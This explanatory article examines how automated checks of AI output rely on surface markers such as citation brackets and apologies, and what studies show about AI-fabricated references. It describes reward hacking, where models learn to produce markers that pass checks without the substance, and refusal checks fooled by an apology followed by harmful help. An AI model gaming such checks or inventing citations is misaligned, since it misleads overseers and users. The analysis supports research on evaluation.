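# Format markers as stand-ins for substance in automated checks of AI output

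## What is a format marker, and why do automated checks use one?

A format marker is a visible feature of a text, such as a citation bracket, an apology or a tidy layout, that evaluators use as a sign of something harder to see. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write far more than anyone can read, so the companies that train them and the researchers who test them leave much of the reading to software. Software can find a citation bracket almost instantly, but checking whether the claim in front of it has any support takes much longer.

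Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether ibuprofen can raise blood pressure. The chatbot answers yes, followed by a bracketed number that refers to a journal article listed below. The bracketed number shows only that the chatbot wrote something formatted as a citation. The article may not exist, it may not report anything about ibuprofen and blood pressure, or the chatbot may have attached it afterwards without relying on it. The claim may also be true even if no good source is cited for it.

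Suppose someone asks a model how to get into a neighbour's locked car. The model apologises and declines to help, but a paragraph later it explains which tool to use and where to push it in. A program that searches for "I'm sorry" would classify this answer as a refusal, even though it gives instructions. The program would also miss a refusal that contains no apology, such as a reply that only suggests asking the neighbour for the key.

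What a check is there to establish is its *target property*: support by a source in the ibuprofen answer, the withholding of harmful help in the answer about the car. A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that stands in for the target property, such as the share of sentences that end in a bracket. So the marker is in the text, and the proxy is the number someone computes from it. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, write the distance between what developers want and what they can score as

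$$\Delta(x,y) = r^{*}(x,y) - \tilde{r}(x,y)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the model's output, $r^{*}$ the true objective and $\tilde{r}$ the proxy. They trace the gap to compression: a simple score has to give the same value to many different outputs. If the score is a count of brackets, a real article and an invented one are worth one point each.

Brackets and apologies are only the most familiar markers. *HARVE* (2026), a paper on models that score text, lists tricks from professional writing, including made-up sources, real citations that do not support the point, and legal disclaimers in place of an answer. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) also lists padding, formulaic openers and closers, and templated structure.

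### Checks in order of cost

The check that takes the least computation is a pattern match, which searches for a fixed phrase or for strings of a given shape, such as a surname followed by a year. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) used such patterns to extract 69,557 citations from 15,150 model responses. Checks that detect refusals by searching for a list of phrases are also pattern matches.

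A structural parser treats the text as an object with parts. It can tell whether a file opens, or whether a reference has a title, an author and a year. *GhostCite* (2026), a study of citation validity, parsed every reference before looking any up. Parsers catch some things that a reader of plain text would miss. In *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (2026), AI agents that had to deliver Word documents sometimes wrote plain text and gave the file a .docx name, and a grader that checked only the text could still award partial credit. But a structural check can also pass a file with no content. *CUA-Gym* (2026), which builds training tasks for agents that operate computers, gives the example of a scoring script that awards 0.3 points if a spreadsheet exists at the right location. An empty file would earn the points, so the project's pipeline rejects such scripts.

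A database lookup is the first check on this ladder that relies much on information outside the text. To check a citation, it searches for the title in an index such as CrossRef, where publishers register their articles. The lookups in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* took a median of 1.2 seconds per citation across three databases. Lookups can be wrong. In *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026), a similar pipeline agreed with human labels on 75 of 100 citations. A match also shows only that the work exists, which *sciwrite-lint* (2026), a tool for checking manuscripts, calls "necessary but insufficient".

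Checking whether a source supports a claim requires reading the source. A trained classifier is a model fitted to labelled examples so that it can sort new texts into fixed classes, such as accurate and inaccurate citations. An AI judge is a general language model asked to grade or compare outputs. In *Understanding before verifying*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried both at the end of the same pipeline and estimated a cost of about 1.1 cents per citation with a classifier and 1.2 cents with GPT-5 mini as judge. The verdict cost next to nothing, and most of the money went on feeding the full text of the cited article to a model that picked out the relevant sentences. In *RefVerifier* (2026), an AI check of a whole manuscript took a median of 634 seconds, most of it spent fetching the references.

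Human experts are the most expensive check, and cheaper checks are usually judged against them. Three specialists labelled the 1,444 citations in He and colleagues' dataset. Their agreement was about 0.75 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so even the expert standard is somewhat inconsistent.

The order is rough, since a small classifier on a local machine can be quicker than a query to a busy database. But how much of the target property a check can assess changes fairly steadily along the ladder.

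### Why the cheap checks prevail

Automated checks use format markers mostly because they have so much to check. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026), a benchmark for citation checkers, uses the machine-learning conference NeurIPS as an example, with about 10,000 submissions of about 50 references each, or half a million references. The paper's own tool took 2.4 seconds per reference, so eight parallel processes would need roughly 42 hours to check them all. The tool therefore runs quick tests first, such as whether the publication year is in the future, and then searches the databases. Quick tests miss many faulty references, though. A check that looked only at whether a reference's DOI (an article's permanent identifier) led anywhere caught 22% of the faulty references in the benchmark.

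Training needs far more scores than a conference does. The Chinese company DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that it trained one reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, on 512 outputs a step for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million outputs. No step can finish until its outputs are scored. If every output held one citation, an AI check at He and colleagues' prices would cost around $59,000, which a large developer could pay. An expert spending five minutes on each would need about 440,000 hours.

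Human experts are too expensive, but price does not fully explain why developers pass over AI judges. DeepSeek also relied on fixed rules in this training because it had seen models exploit learned scorers during large runs, and retraining those scorers takes computing power and complicates the work. A rule gives the same result every time and never needs retraining. That is an advantage when the rule can compare a final answer in mathematics with the known solution, but the only rules available for checking harmlessness or whether a source supports a claim may be rules about appearance.

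*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the general problem with an imaginary cleaning robot. Its designers want to know how happy a user would be with the office if they spent a few hours inspecting it. They cannot get that judgement for every training example, so they use approximations that take less effort to check, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor.

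### How a score enters training

A language model starts out as a *base model*, which has learned only to predict text. *Post-training* is the set of later stages that turn it into an assistant, and any of these stages can use a check's score.

In supervised training, developers adjust a model to make answers like the given examples more likely. Often a model wrote those examples and a check filtered them, so the marker the check tests for appears more often in the text that the new model imitates.

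Preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of answers in which a person or an AI judge has picked the better one. It shifts the model towards the preferred answer and away from the other. If answers with brackets are preferred more often than their content justifies, the model learns to write brackets.

A reward model learns from the same kind of comparison, but it outputs a number that predicts how highly the judge in those comparisons would rate an answer. DeepSeek trained a reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of answers, using one of its earlier models as the judge. It kept the winning and losing answers similar in length to stop the reward model from scoring answers higher simply for being long.

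In reinforcement learning, a reward model, judge or rule scores answers the model writes, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more likely. (GRPO, the method DeepSeek used, rewards each answer relative to others for the same prompt.) Reinforcement learning is the most direct way for a model to pick up a marker, because the model can produce a feature that no training example contained and the update will strengthen it if it scores well.

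Sometimes developers reward the marker on purpose. DeepSeek gave DeepSeek-R1-Zero a format reward for enclosing its reasoning in designated tags, and added this with equal weight to the reward for a correct answer. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) uses a smaller format bonus: a correct answer scores 1.1 if well formatted and 1.0 if not, while a wrong answer scores 0.1 if well formatted and 0 if not. A model can therefore earn 0.1 without solving the problem. *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* multiplies the format and content scores instead of adding them. An invalid file scores zero, and a valid file receives only the score for its contents, so correct formatting is required but earns nothing by itself. In the run it reports, training reward collapsed after step 40 without this rule and improved steadily with it.

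### Goodhart's law and reward hacking

Goodhart's law holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once somebody uses it for control. It comes from the economist Charles Goodhart's essay on British monetary policy, *Problems of monetary management* (1975). Central banks had adopted monetary measures as targets because of their relationship to inflation, but the relationship then failed in most cases, according to *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020). The familiar wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 paper on the auditing of British universities, *‘Improving ratings’*.

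Reward hacking means scoring well on a proxy while doing worse on what the proxy stands for. Amodei and colleagues list it as one of five practical problems in AI safety. They suggest that a cleaning robot's success might ordinarily be proportional to the amount of bleach it uses. But if the robot is rewarded for using bleach, it may pour the bleach down the drain.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of the term. It calls a proxy unhackable if raising the expected proxy score can never lower the expected true reward, and it proves that, across all possible ways of behaving, only trivial cases meet that condition. Almost every check is hackable by this standard, so it doesn't help much in choosing between checks. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives a more usable definition. A score counts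 as a proxy if it correlates with the true goal under a *base policy*, meaning some starting pattern of behaviour. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the score leads to behaviour that achieves the true goal less well than the base policy did.

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing the measure too far is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal, that is, on how likely very large discrepancies are.

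### A worked example

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 answers, half are sound. Of the sound answers, 90% have the marker, as do 20% of the unsound ones.

| | Sound | Unsound | Share sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, with marker | 450 | 100 | 82% |
| Before training, without marker | 50 | 400 | 11% |
| After training, with marker | 500 | 500 | 50% |

Before training, 550 of the 1,000 answers pass the check, and 450 of those are sound. The check is useful at this point, because a marked answer has an 82% chance of being sound. Training against the check then teaches the model to put the marker on every answer. All 1,000 answers now pass, and a marked answer has a 50% chance of being sound, the same as an answer picked at random. Someone who watches only the pass rate sees it rise from 55% to 100%.

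The model in this example gives 500 sound answers both before and after training, so it has not become worse. This is the weak form of Goodhart's law. It is not yet reward hacking by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, but it would be if training had also reduced the number of sound answers, say to 400.

The 82% also depends on how many of the answers are sound to begin with. If only 100 of the 1,000 were sound and the marker rates stayed the same, 90 sound and 180 unsound answers would pass, so a third of the answers that passed would be sound. Kim and colleagues apply the same arithmetic to citation checkers, where fabricated references are rare. If 2% of references are fabricated, about 16% of the flags from the best independent checker they tested are correct.

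### Three ways for a marker to mislead

A check full of empty markers can come about in different ways, and a count of markers after training does not separate them.

The marker may have been weak evidence even before training. If 90% of sound answers and 85% of unsound ones carried it from the start, a marked answer was sound with probability 51%, so the marker had little value to lose. Laidlaw and colleagues make a related point with an extreme case, a score equal to the true reward with its sign reversed. Optimising that score does damage, but they would not call it reward hacking, because the score was never a reasonable proxy. To show that a marker lost its value under training, as it does in the table, a study needs the marker's rates among sound and unsound answers both before and after training.

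The model may also have simply done what the prompt asked. An instruction to give a source for every sentence can bring the marker rate close to 100% without any training, and the 82% still falls towards 50%. Giving the same prompt to the model before and after training, then repeating the comparison without the instruction, would show whether this happened.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's prompt told the model to put its reasoning between tags, and training also rewarded the model for using them. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce the work, cites a finding that models given a well-designed prompt and rewarded only for accuracy still learned the desired format quickly. The tags in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's output are therefore poor evidence of what the format reward did.

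## How often do AI-written citations refer to works that do not exist?

Studies that ask models for references and look each one up find that anywhere from zero to 98% do not exist, depending on the model and the request. Studies that check the reference lists of published papers, where authors, moderators and reviewers have all had a chance to remove fake references, mostly find rates below 1%.

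### Asking models for references

In *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, Walters and Wilder (2023) found that GPT-3.5 had fabricated 55% of its references and GPT-4 18%. They had asked the two models, then behind ChatGPT, to write short literature reviews on 42 topics typical of first-year college essays, each with at least five scholarly sources. They searched for all 636 references, and where a work seemed not to exist, they also browsed the journal issue that should have contained it.

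A work counted as real if its title and authors matched, or nearly matched, those of an actual work. A real article cited with the wrong journal or year counted as a citation error. 43% of GPT-3.5's real references and 24% of GPT-4's had at least one substantive error. A reader can still find a work from a flawed citation with some effort, which is impossible if the work was fabricated.

The audit in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, whose lookups came up earlier, covers ten models from six developers. Each model received requests for references in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI. Some requests were for "recent and influential" works and others for "seminal and foundational" ones. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* scores each reference against the closest database record:

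$$s = 60\,T + 20\,A + 20\,Y$$

Here $T$ is the overlap between the words of the two titles, $A$ is the overlap between the author lists, and $Y$ is the agreement of the years. Each ranges from 0 to 1. A reference that scores 80 or more is confirmed, and any lower-scoring reference counts as hallucinated in the headline figures. By that rule, GPT-5-mini had the lowest hallucination rate, 11.4%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest, 56.8%.

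The measured rate depends heavily on the threshold. A reference with the right authors and year but without a subtitle that made up half the words of the title scores 30 + 20 + 20 = 70, which counts as hallucinated at the threshold of 80. With the threshold at 65, the rates run from 9.3% to 23.8%, and the rate over all ten models falls from 41.7% to 17.4%. The lower threshold probably gives a better estimate of how many references don't exist, because an AI checker with web search found that 71 of 75 sampled references that failed at 80 but passed at 65 were real. Most of the references that failed at 80 were distorted versions of real works, and only 6% of them, or about 2.5% of all references, bore no detectable resemblance to any indexed work.

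Fabrication rates also varied with the request. They were lowest in the field of AI (26.6%) and highest in structural engineering (50.1%), which fits the idea that models do better where their training data included more of the literature. Every model also did worse on recent works than on foundational ones. The reported rates, 74.1% for recent works and 55.0% for foundational ones, are both above the overall rate of 41.7%, so they cannot describe the same set of citations as the overall rate. The direction of this effect is therefore more reliable than its size.

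When the ten models were asked the same topical questions without a request for references, they produced no formal citations in 3,030 answers. A fabrication rate measured by asking for sources is therefore little guide to how often ordinary answers contain fake ones. It also does not explain why a model invents a source when it could decline. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), a pre-registered study, looks for an explanation in post-training.

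Some models decline to give a reference, which complicates any ranking. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, took 69 passages from published biomedical papers, removed one reference from each, and asked models without web search to supply it. They searched four indexes for every title and counted a response as fabricated if no indexed paper matched. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, 10.2% of responses, but it declined 52.1% of the time, and 21.3% of the references it did give were fabricated. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which rarely declined, fabricated 13.0%. At the other end, the small model Ministral 3B fabricated 98.4%.

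Newer models were better but still unreliable when citing from memory. The five tested models released in 2026 fabricated 35.3% of their responses and got every field right in 31.8%. The passages may have been unusually hard, because in 50 of the 69 the missing reference was itself a published fabrication, and there may have been no obvious real paper to name.

### Search tools and the newest models

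Most people who ask for references now use a model that can search the web. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash with their own search tools on. They asked for the BibTeX entry (a structured record that reference software can read) for each of 931 papers in AI, medicine, materials science and quantum computing. Each prompt gave the paper's title and usually only the first author. Some papers were highly cited, some were obscure, and some had appeared in 2025 or 2026, mostly too late to be in the models' training data.

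Rules compared nine fields in each entry with database records, allowing for variant journal names and for papers with both a preprint (a version posted before peer review) and a published version. An AI judge decided the 6.4% of fields that the rules could not settle. Of about 23,000 fields, 83.6% were correct, 10.1% missing, 3.5% partly correct, 1.8% fabricated and 1.0% taken from another work or the wrong version. Only 50.9% of entries were correct in every field.

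| Field | Correct, highly cited papers | Correct, papers from 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Entry type | 99.4% | 72.4% |
| Year | 98.7% | 67.0% |
| Journal or conference | 97.4% | 67.0% |
| Author | 97.3% | 79.8% |
| Pages | 93.2% | 41.4% |
| Title | 90.6% | 71.6% |
| DOI | 90.0% | 52.2% |
| Volume | 89.8% | 57.2% |
| Issue number | 74.1% | 59.3% |

The author figures overstate the models' accuracy, since the rule checked only the first author's surname, which the prompt already supplied. When Rao and Callison-Burch required all the surnames, accuracy over the whole set fell from 90.7% to 79.6%. The drop for recent papers suggests that models still rely on memory when they have a search tool. The models searched for more than 97% of the recent papers, so failing to search explains little of the drop.

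These figures are hard to compare with the earlier ones because the user had already named a real paper. The model therefore had little occasion to invent one, and the study mostly measures metadata errors. These errors fell when a separate tool fetched the official record and the model then revised its entry, after which 78.3% of entries were entirely correct.

Models have more opportunity to invent sources when requests are open-ended, even if they can search. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) measured how often models invented web addresses. The rate was 4.8% for eight models with search and 10.7% for two "deep research" agents, which run many searches and write a long report. Google's agent had a rate of 13.3%, and OpenAI's had a rate of 3.5%. About 10% of the OpenAI agent's links failed to open, but most of those pages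 had once existed. A checker that counted every dead link as an invention would have nearly tripled the agent's reported rate.

Fabrication can also depend on the length of the list. In *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools*, a cardiology test, no tool fabricated references in lists of up to ten. When asked for longer lists, ChatGPT-5 fabricated ten references, or 17%, all after the eleventh entry. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* found that the default ChatGPT-5 fabricated 195 of 2,736 references on orthopaedic guidelines, or about 7%. Repeated references can distort such percentages. In *Accuracy, Relevance, and Redundancy of ChatGPT-5.3 References in Open Fracture Management*, the model cited the same review article under more than half of 15 topics. It cited the article correctly, so that one source accounted for most of the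 references scored as fully accurate.

*NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) provides good figures on legal citations for models available in November 2026. It gave 33 models questions from Thai court cases and checked every section of law they cited against the country's statute book. Working from memory, Claude Fable 5.1 cited 6,157 sections without inventing any. Claude Fable 5.2 invented one of its 4,940 citations, and Gemini 4 Argon invented one of its 3,692. Some small open-weight models (those whose developers publish the trained parameters) did far worse, and one invented 53% of its citations. With a search tool, all 13 proprietary models invented none or almost none of their citations. Several models that never or rarely called the tool still invented about a fifth of theirs.

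The best current models can cite with almost no invented references, at least in this setting. It is less clear whether they do as well with journal articles. Statutes are easier to guess, because most numbers within the range of a long code belong to real sections. A guessed article title almost never matches a real paper.

### The anatomy of a fabricated reference

Fabricated references typically contain real details. In Walters and Wilder's sample, 98% of the fabricated journal articles named a real journal. İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, found nine references he calls chimeric in recent surveys of AI research, each combining pieces of real publications into one that does not exist. One cites a paper called ContrastiveMix, on understanding speech that mixes languages, by Lin, Chen and Liu. The real ContrastiveMix, from the same conference, is by Do, Lee and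 Hwang and is about searching for documents across languages.

The author names in fabricated citations may be real or invented. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, found that authors in suspect references were 22% less likely than usual to match any known researcher. Those who did match tended to be prominent, with 69% more publications than authors in comparable real references. Partly invented author lists are also common. Among references that Topaz and colleagues could trace to a real paper, only 51.7% had a correct author list. In most of the others, the model got the first author right and made up the rest.

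Fabricated references pass format checks because they are formatted like real ones. Every reference in Walters and Wilder's sample followed APA style, which is common in the social sciences. Over 40% had small errors, mostly in capitalisation, but the same kinds of error appeared in real and fabricated references. A pattern match or a structural parser would accept them all. Checking for links would not have helped either, because among GPT-3.5's references, 18% of the fabricated works had a link, compared with 5% of the real ones.

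Even a lookup can pass a fabrication if it tests one part at a time. İlter found a reference to Self-Refine, a well-known AI paper, with the correct identifier but an invented author list and an altered title. A program that only asks whether the identifier leads somewhere would accept it. The reverse also occurs. One model in Topaz and colleagues' test gave the exact title of a cardiovascular study with the PubMed number of a paper on orthodontics. (PubMed is the main index of biomedical papers.)

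The form of a reference gives some evidence of whether the work exists. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* includes a classifier that uses only the text of a reference. Given one real and one hallucinated reference, it ranked them correctly about 88% of the time, or 83% for references from models not included in its training data. Hallucinated references listed fewer authors, and 5% of them used "et al.", compared with 22% of real ones. The "hallucinated" labels depended partly on author overlap, so some of the classifier's success may be circular. A model trained against the classifier could presumably learn to write "et al." more often.

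A better clue is that fabricated citations vary from one attempt to the next. In the same audit, 16.5% of the titles that only one model gave were confirmed in databases, compared with 95.6% of those that at least three models gave. Topaz and colleagues similarly found that, for the 50 passages that had once carried a published fake citation, the models rarely reproduced the fake and generally invented a different one.

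### Counting fabrications in published papers

Zhao and colleagues checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from the preprint servers arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computing), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social science and law), and from PubMed Central, an archive of published biomedical articles. They compared only titles. A first search in two large indexes matched 95.1% of references. The researchers then used a language model to set aside entries that were not academic works, cleaned up badly extracted titles and searched again, which left 1.54% unmatched. A final search in Google Scholar matched some of the rest.

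An unmatched title may still be real. It may belong to an obscure report, or the software may have garbled it. Zhao and colleagues therefore do not try to say which references are fabricated. They use the period before language models came into wide use to estimate how often ordinary references fail to match, and attribute the later excess to AI. In simplified form (the paper fits a regression),

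$$h_t = u_t - b$$

where $u_t$ is the share of references unmatched in month $t$, $b$ the share unmatched before language models, and $h_t$ the estimated share of hallucinated references. If 1.0% of references failed to match in 2021 and 1.4% fail now, the estimate is 0.4%.

The unmatched share was fairly stable until late 2022, rose in 2023 and climbed most steeply from mid-2024. By August 2025 the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central. Zhao and colleagues' data ended that month. Assuming the trend continued, they estimate 146,932 hallucinated citations in the four collections in 2025. The hallucinated citations were thinly spread. Papers with a small share of unmatched references became much more common, while the share of arXiv papers with at least half their references unmatched rose by only 0.1 percentage points.

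The estimate depends on $b$ staying constant. If authors now cite more very recent papers that the indexes have not yet added, some of the excess has nothing to do with AI. Papers and subfields whose prose shows more signs of AI writing also have more unmatched references, which is further evidence that AI is a main cause. But the correlation across subfields is moderate (0.44), and none of this evidence can prove that a particular reference was fabricated. The estimate can also be too low, because the method misses fabrications that use a real title, as well as real works cited for claims they do not make, which Zhao and colleagues think are more common.

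In a May 2026 letter to *The Lancet*, Maxim Topaz and several of the same colleagues had examined nearly 2.5 million papers published in PubMed Central between January 2023 and February 2026, and identified 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 of them. The rate of fabricated references rose more than twelvefold. The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*, which defines the rate more precisely than other news reports, gives it as about 4 per 10,000 papers in 2023, 51.3 in the last quarter of 2025 and 56.9 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

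The letter's totals confirm this. Its 4,046 fabrications among 97.1 million checked references come to 0.4 per 10,000 references over the whole period, so the rate cannot have been 4 or more per 10,000 references throughout. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) puts the share of papers affected at one in 2,828 for 2023 and one in 277 (about 36 per 10,000) for early 2026. The number of fabrications per 10,000 papers is higher than this share because some papers contain more than one.

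### Why one audit found 4,046 and the other estimated 146,932

Coverage explains some of the gap, because Zhao and colleagues included three preprint servers, and one of them, SSRN, has by far the highest rate. But they estimate 8,140 hallucinated citations in PubMed Central alone in August 2025, twice what the Lancet team found there in three years. The Lancet team's rate for late 2025, divided by the roughly 39 references it checked per paper, is about 0.013% of references. Zhao and colleagues' rate for the same archive is 0.27%, about twenty times higher.

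The Lancet team's total is best read as a minimum because its method could catch only an unusual kind of fabrication. According to HealthDay (2026), the team kept only references that carried a PubMed identifier and excluded the remaining 23%. A work that does not exist has no identifier, so a fabricated reference could enter the sample only if it carried another paper's number. The team then flagged a reference only if its title was missing from four databases. According to Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026), the team also checked how often its flags were right but not how many fabrications it had missed.

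İlter read the reference lists of 50 surveys on language models and generative AI posted between September 2025 and January 2026, and examined every doubtful entry. He found 13 fabrications among 9,012 references, or 0.14%. That is about a third of Zhao and colleagues' rate for arXiv and ten times the Lancet rate. Eleven of the 13 were in two papers, so the figure could easily have been higher or lower, but it suggests that the arXiv estimate is roughly the right order of magnitude.

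Both large audits found a steep rise from the middle of 2024, despite their different methods. Neither shows who or what produced a given reference. The Lancet team names paper mills (businesses that sell fake research papers) and deliberate misconduct as other possible causes.

### When a failed lookup is not a fabrication

İlter's 0.14% replaced the figure he reported in January 2026, when he found that 17.0% of the citations in the same 50 surveys led nowhere and took this as a sign of widespread hallucination. A reader's question prompted him to recheck. His software had read the references from PDF files, where missing spaces joined identifiers to the words after them, so genuine DOIs failed to open. It had also mistaken pieces of tables for references. Of the 939 citations he had called phantoms, 652 led to the correct work in the new audit, and none matched a fabricated reference.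 The software had also found no citations in 16 of the papers, which contained nine of the 13 fabricated references.

Zhao and colleagues also had to read many references from PDF files. Their subtraction corrects for references garbled by the software to the extent that the garbling was just as common before 2023. A study that treats every failed lookup as a fabrication makes no such correction.

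The share of failed lookups that turn out to be fabrications varies widely. *Citing Less Critically* (2026), a study of how models choose citations, checked 100 unmatched titles from each of two models and classified 79% of GPT-5.1's and 97% of Claude 3.5 Haiku's as hallucinations, although both figures include real works cited under an inaccurate title. The share is much lower in published papers. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), which examined computing education research, began with 464 suspicious references and could verify 30 as fabricated.

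Software for authors and editors has the same weakness. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five tools on 104 references, 33 of which had problems. RefChecker caught 32 of the 33 but also flagged 36 of the 71 sound references. HalluCiteChecker wrongly flagged only 20 sound references but missed 15 of the 33. İlter's remedy is to record "not found" and "not checked" as separate outcomes and to leave some references unresolved. Four references in his audit remained unresolved, and counting them all as fabricated would raise the fabrication rate from 0.14% to 0.19%.

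Even if every lookup worked, studies would still differ in what they count as a nonexistent work. The table shows how the rules of six studies classify a reference with a real title but entirely wrong authors.

| Study | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Walters and Wilder | Fabricated, because title and authors must both match |
| *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* | Confirmed if the title and year are exact (60 + 20 points) |
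| Topaz and colleagues, 26 models | Real paper; any author error counts separately |
| Zhao and colleagues | Matched, because only the title counts |
| İlter | Verified, because he compared authors only for references that had failed the title check |
| *Testing Our Foundations* | Fabricated |

Fabricated citations, as defined here, include this case. By that standard, the audits by Zhao and colleagues and by İlter undercount fabrications, as do the prompted studies that match mainly on titles. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* undercounts them too, but it also overcounts because its strict threshold rejects many real works cited with imperfect titles.

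### What moderators and reviewers caught

Moderators at arXiv screen submissions before they appear, though not specifically for fake references. Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 manuscripts that the moderators had rejected and estimated that 2.2% of the references in them were hallucinated by August 2025, 4.5 times the rate in accepted manuscripts. Moderation therefore removes some fabricated references. But because far more manuscripts are accepted than rejected, an estimated 78.8% of non-existent citations were in accepted manuscripts.

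Peer review removed even fewer hallucinated references. Zhao and colleagues checked the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references and estimate that 85.3% of the hallucinated ones remained. Journals in the top tenth by impact had markedly lower rates and those in the bottom tenth markedly higher ones, with no steady trend in between.

In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) found nearly 300 papers with at least one hallucinated reference at three leading language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent meeting. Russinovich and colleagues, cited in *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026), reported that about one in twenty papers at NeurIPS and the security conference USENIX Security in 2025 had two or more references that were probably fabricated. The organisers of ACL 2026,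 another language-technology conference, caught such references in more than 100 papers during a final check before publication, but they had already accepted those papers.

Corrections after publication are rare. At the time of the Lancet team's audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers, according to a press release from the University of Eastern Finland, where one member of the team works. In one paper, 18 of 30 references were fabricated. Other articles had already cited some of the fabricated works, and some appeared in systematic reviews, which doctors use to decide on treatment.

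## How can a checker tell whether a real source supports the claim?

A citation can lead to a real work and still mislead the reader. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, asked Lexis+ AI, a legal research tool, for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. The tool named *Luther v. Locke* and gave a linked citation to a real federal case, but a different judge wrote that opinion. LexisNexis, which makes the tool, had advertised "linked hallucination-free legal citations".

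### Five tests for a citation

A thorough check would put each citation through five tests.

| Test | What a citation that passes may still do |
|---|---|
| It is well formed | Name a work that nobody wrote |
| The work exists | Give the wrong authors, year or identifier |
| The details identify that work | Lead to a work that does not support the claim |
| The work's content supports the claim | Come from a search for support after the model had answered from memory |
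| The model relied on the work | Rest on a weak or outdated source |

Software can run the first three tests with a parser and a database. A reference that passes all three identifies a real work, but the citation may still be misgrounded, meaning that the work does not support the claim. Magesh and colleagues give the example of a statement that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage, followed by a citation to *Miranda v. Arizona*. The statement is correct and the case is real, but the case is about police questioning.

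The fourth test requires a person or a model to read the source. It does not check whether the source is right, so an answer that accurately reports a false web page passes. The fifth test concerns how the model produced the answer, which a checker cannot determine from the answer or the source alone.

A citation can link to a different source from the one it names, but the linked source may still contain the information. Such a citation fails an early test and passes a later one. *Prompt matters*, a study of chatbot answers about a urological condition, has a category for these citations. A checker that follows the link would accept them, but one that looks up the named source would reject them.

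A source can pass all five checks and still be unsuitable. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, adds a check for whether the source is adequate for the reader's intended use. That depends on factors such as the study's design, its date and the people it covered.

### From an answer to a score

To apply the fourth test to a whole answer, an attribution check first splits the answer into claims. ALCE, a benchmark introduced in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023), mostly splits answers by sentence. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) audited the AI-written summaries that Google places above its search results, and split them more finely. A language model rewrote each summary as single facts, replacing pronouns with names so that each fact made sense alone. This produced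 98,020 claims from 7,491 summaries, about 13 each. The choice of unit affects the score. If one of three facts in a sentence is unsupported, a check by sentence fails the whole sentence, whereas a check by fact records two passes and one failure.

The checker then links each claim to its citations. In *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), Onweller, Lumer and colleagues tested research agents with a parser that applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. Writers often intend this, but the rule can also attach a source to a sentence the source was never meant to support. Xu and colleagues compared each claim with every source cited in the same summary. This is more lenient because a claim can pass even if the citation beside it points to the wrong page.

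Next, the checker has to fetch the sources, which is often hard. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of research on AI search, cites an audit by Allaham and Diakopoulos in which 27.1% of cited addresses yielded no text, because the page was inaccessible, gone or not a text document. Checkers differ in how they treat such cases. Onweller and colleagues count a page that does not open as a failed link. Dropping these pages from the count can hide invented addresses. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* points out that support scores overstate reliability if they assume that every cited address exists.

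With the text in hand, a model or a person judges support. Xu and colleagues used five labels:

| Label | Meaning | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | A source directly supports the claim | 84.6% |
| Vague | The sources support it only in broader terms or by inference | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | The sources conflict | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | A source contradicts the claim | 2.7% |
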